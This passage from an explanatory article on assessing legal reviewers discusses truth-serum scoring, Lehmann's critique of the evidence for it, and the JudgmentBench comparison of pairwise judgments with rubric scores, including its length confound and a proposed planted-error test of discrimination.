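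A firm could use the surprisingly popular answer as its answer key. In the example of the 100 lawyers, that answer is "the memo is wrong," so a reviewer who was 95% confident the memo was right would get a heavy Brier penalty instead of the tiny one the majority verdict would give. Which penalty is fairer depends on whether the forty objectors know something the others don't or just belong to a school of thought whose size people underestimate.

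The truth serum itself scores a choice between answers and doesn't measure calibration. A firm could offer "under 50%," "50 to 80%" and "over 80%" as the choices, but that would at most encourage reviewers to report their confidence honestly, and an honest reviewer can still be overconfident.

There is also little evidence that the formula makes people more honest. According to Lehmann, most experiments told participants that honesty would maximise their payments, without explaining the scoring. Those assurances made answers slightly but consistently more accurate, for example by reducing the number of invented names that people claimed to recognise. The same assurances might have worked with any formula, or with none. Lehmann calls giving such assurances the "intimidation method" and warns that people may stop trusting them, since nobody can guarantee in advance that honest answers will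 earn more. He concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these methods for business use.

### Comparing memos instead of rating them

Lawyers who can't agree on what mark a memo deserves may still agree that it is better than another memo. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of judgment on 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. An AI model wrote the answers, following instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. On some tasks, 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience scored answers against a rubric, a detailed list of points to award or deduct. On others, they chose the better of two answers. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

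| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended order, all lawyers pooled (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Share of individual judgments in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row overstates what a firm could expect from one reviewer because it combines about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels on a task. A single choice matched the intended order only two-thirds of the time.

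Length also complicates the result. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer meant to be better was also longer. Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 of their pairs again, after the researchers had replaced each weaker answer with a new one longer than the excellent answer. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs, but now preferred it in only 43.7%. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, so this drop doesn't prove that the lawyers were judging by length alone. But Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the original preference for better work was associated with length, and suggest that comparisons may be faster partly because lawyers use shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer.

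The rubrics might also have done better if other experts had written them. They have one clear advantage over comparisons, which is that they show which points an answer missed rather than only which answer the lawyer preferred.

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* never stated a probability that an answer was correct, so the paper contains no evidence about calibration. Statisticians can use many comparisons to estimate the probability that lawyers will prefer one memo to another, but this is different from the probability that the memo is correct, because a lawyer can confidently choose the better of two memos when both are wrong.

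Comparisons could still measure discrimination. A firm could take many sound memos, plant an error in a copy of each without changing its length, and pair each flawed copy with a sound memo on an unrelated matter. Reviewers would then choose the memo they think is more likely to be right. The share of correct choices would estimate how often a reviewer ranks a sound memo above a flawed one, which is what AUC measures. The paired memos would have to be unrelated because comparing two copies of the same memo would show reviewers where to look for the error.
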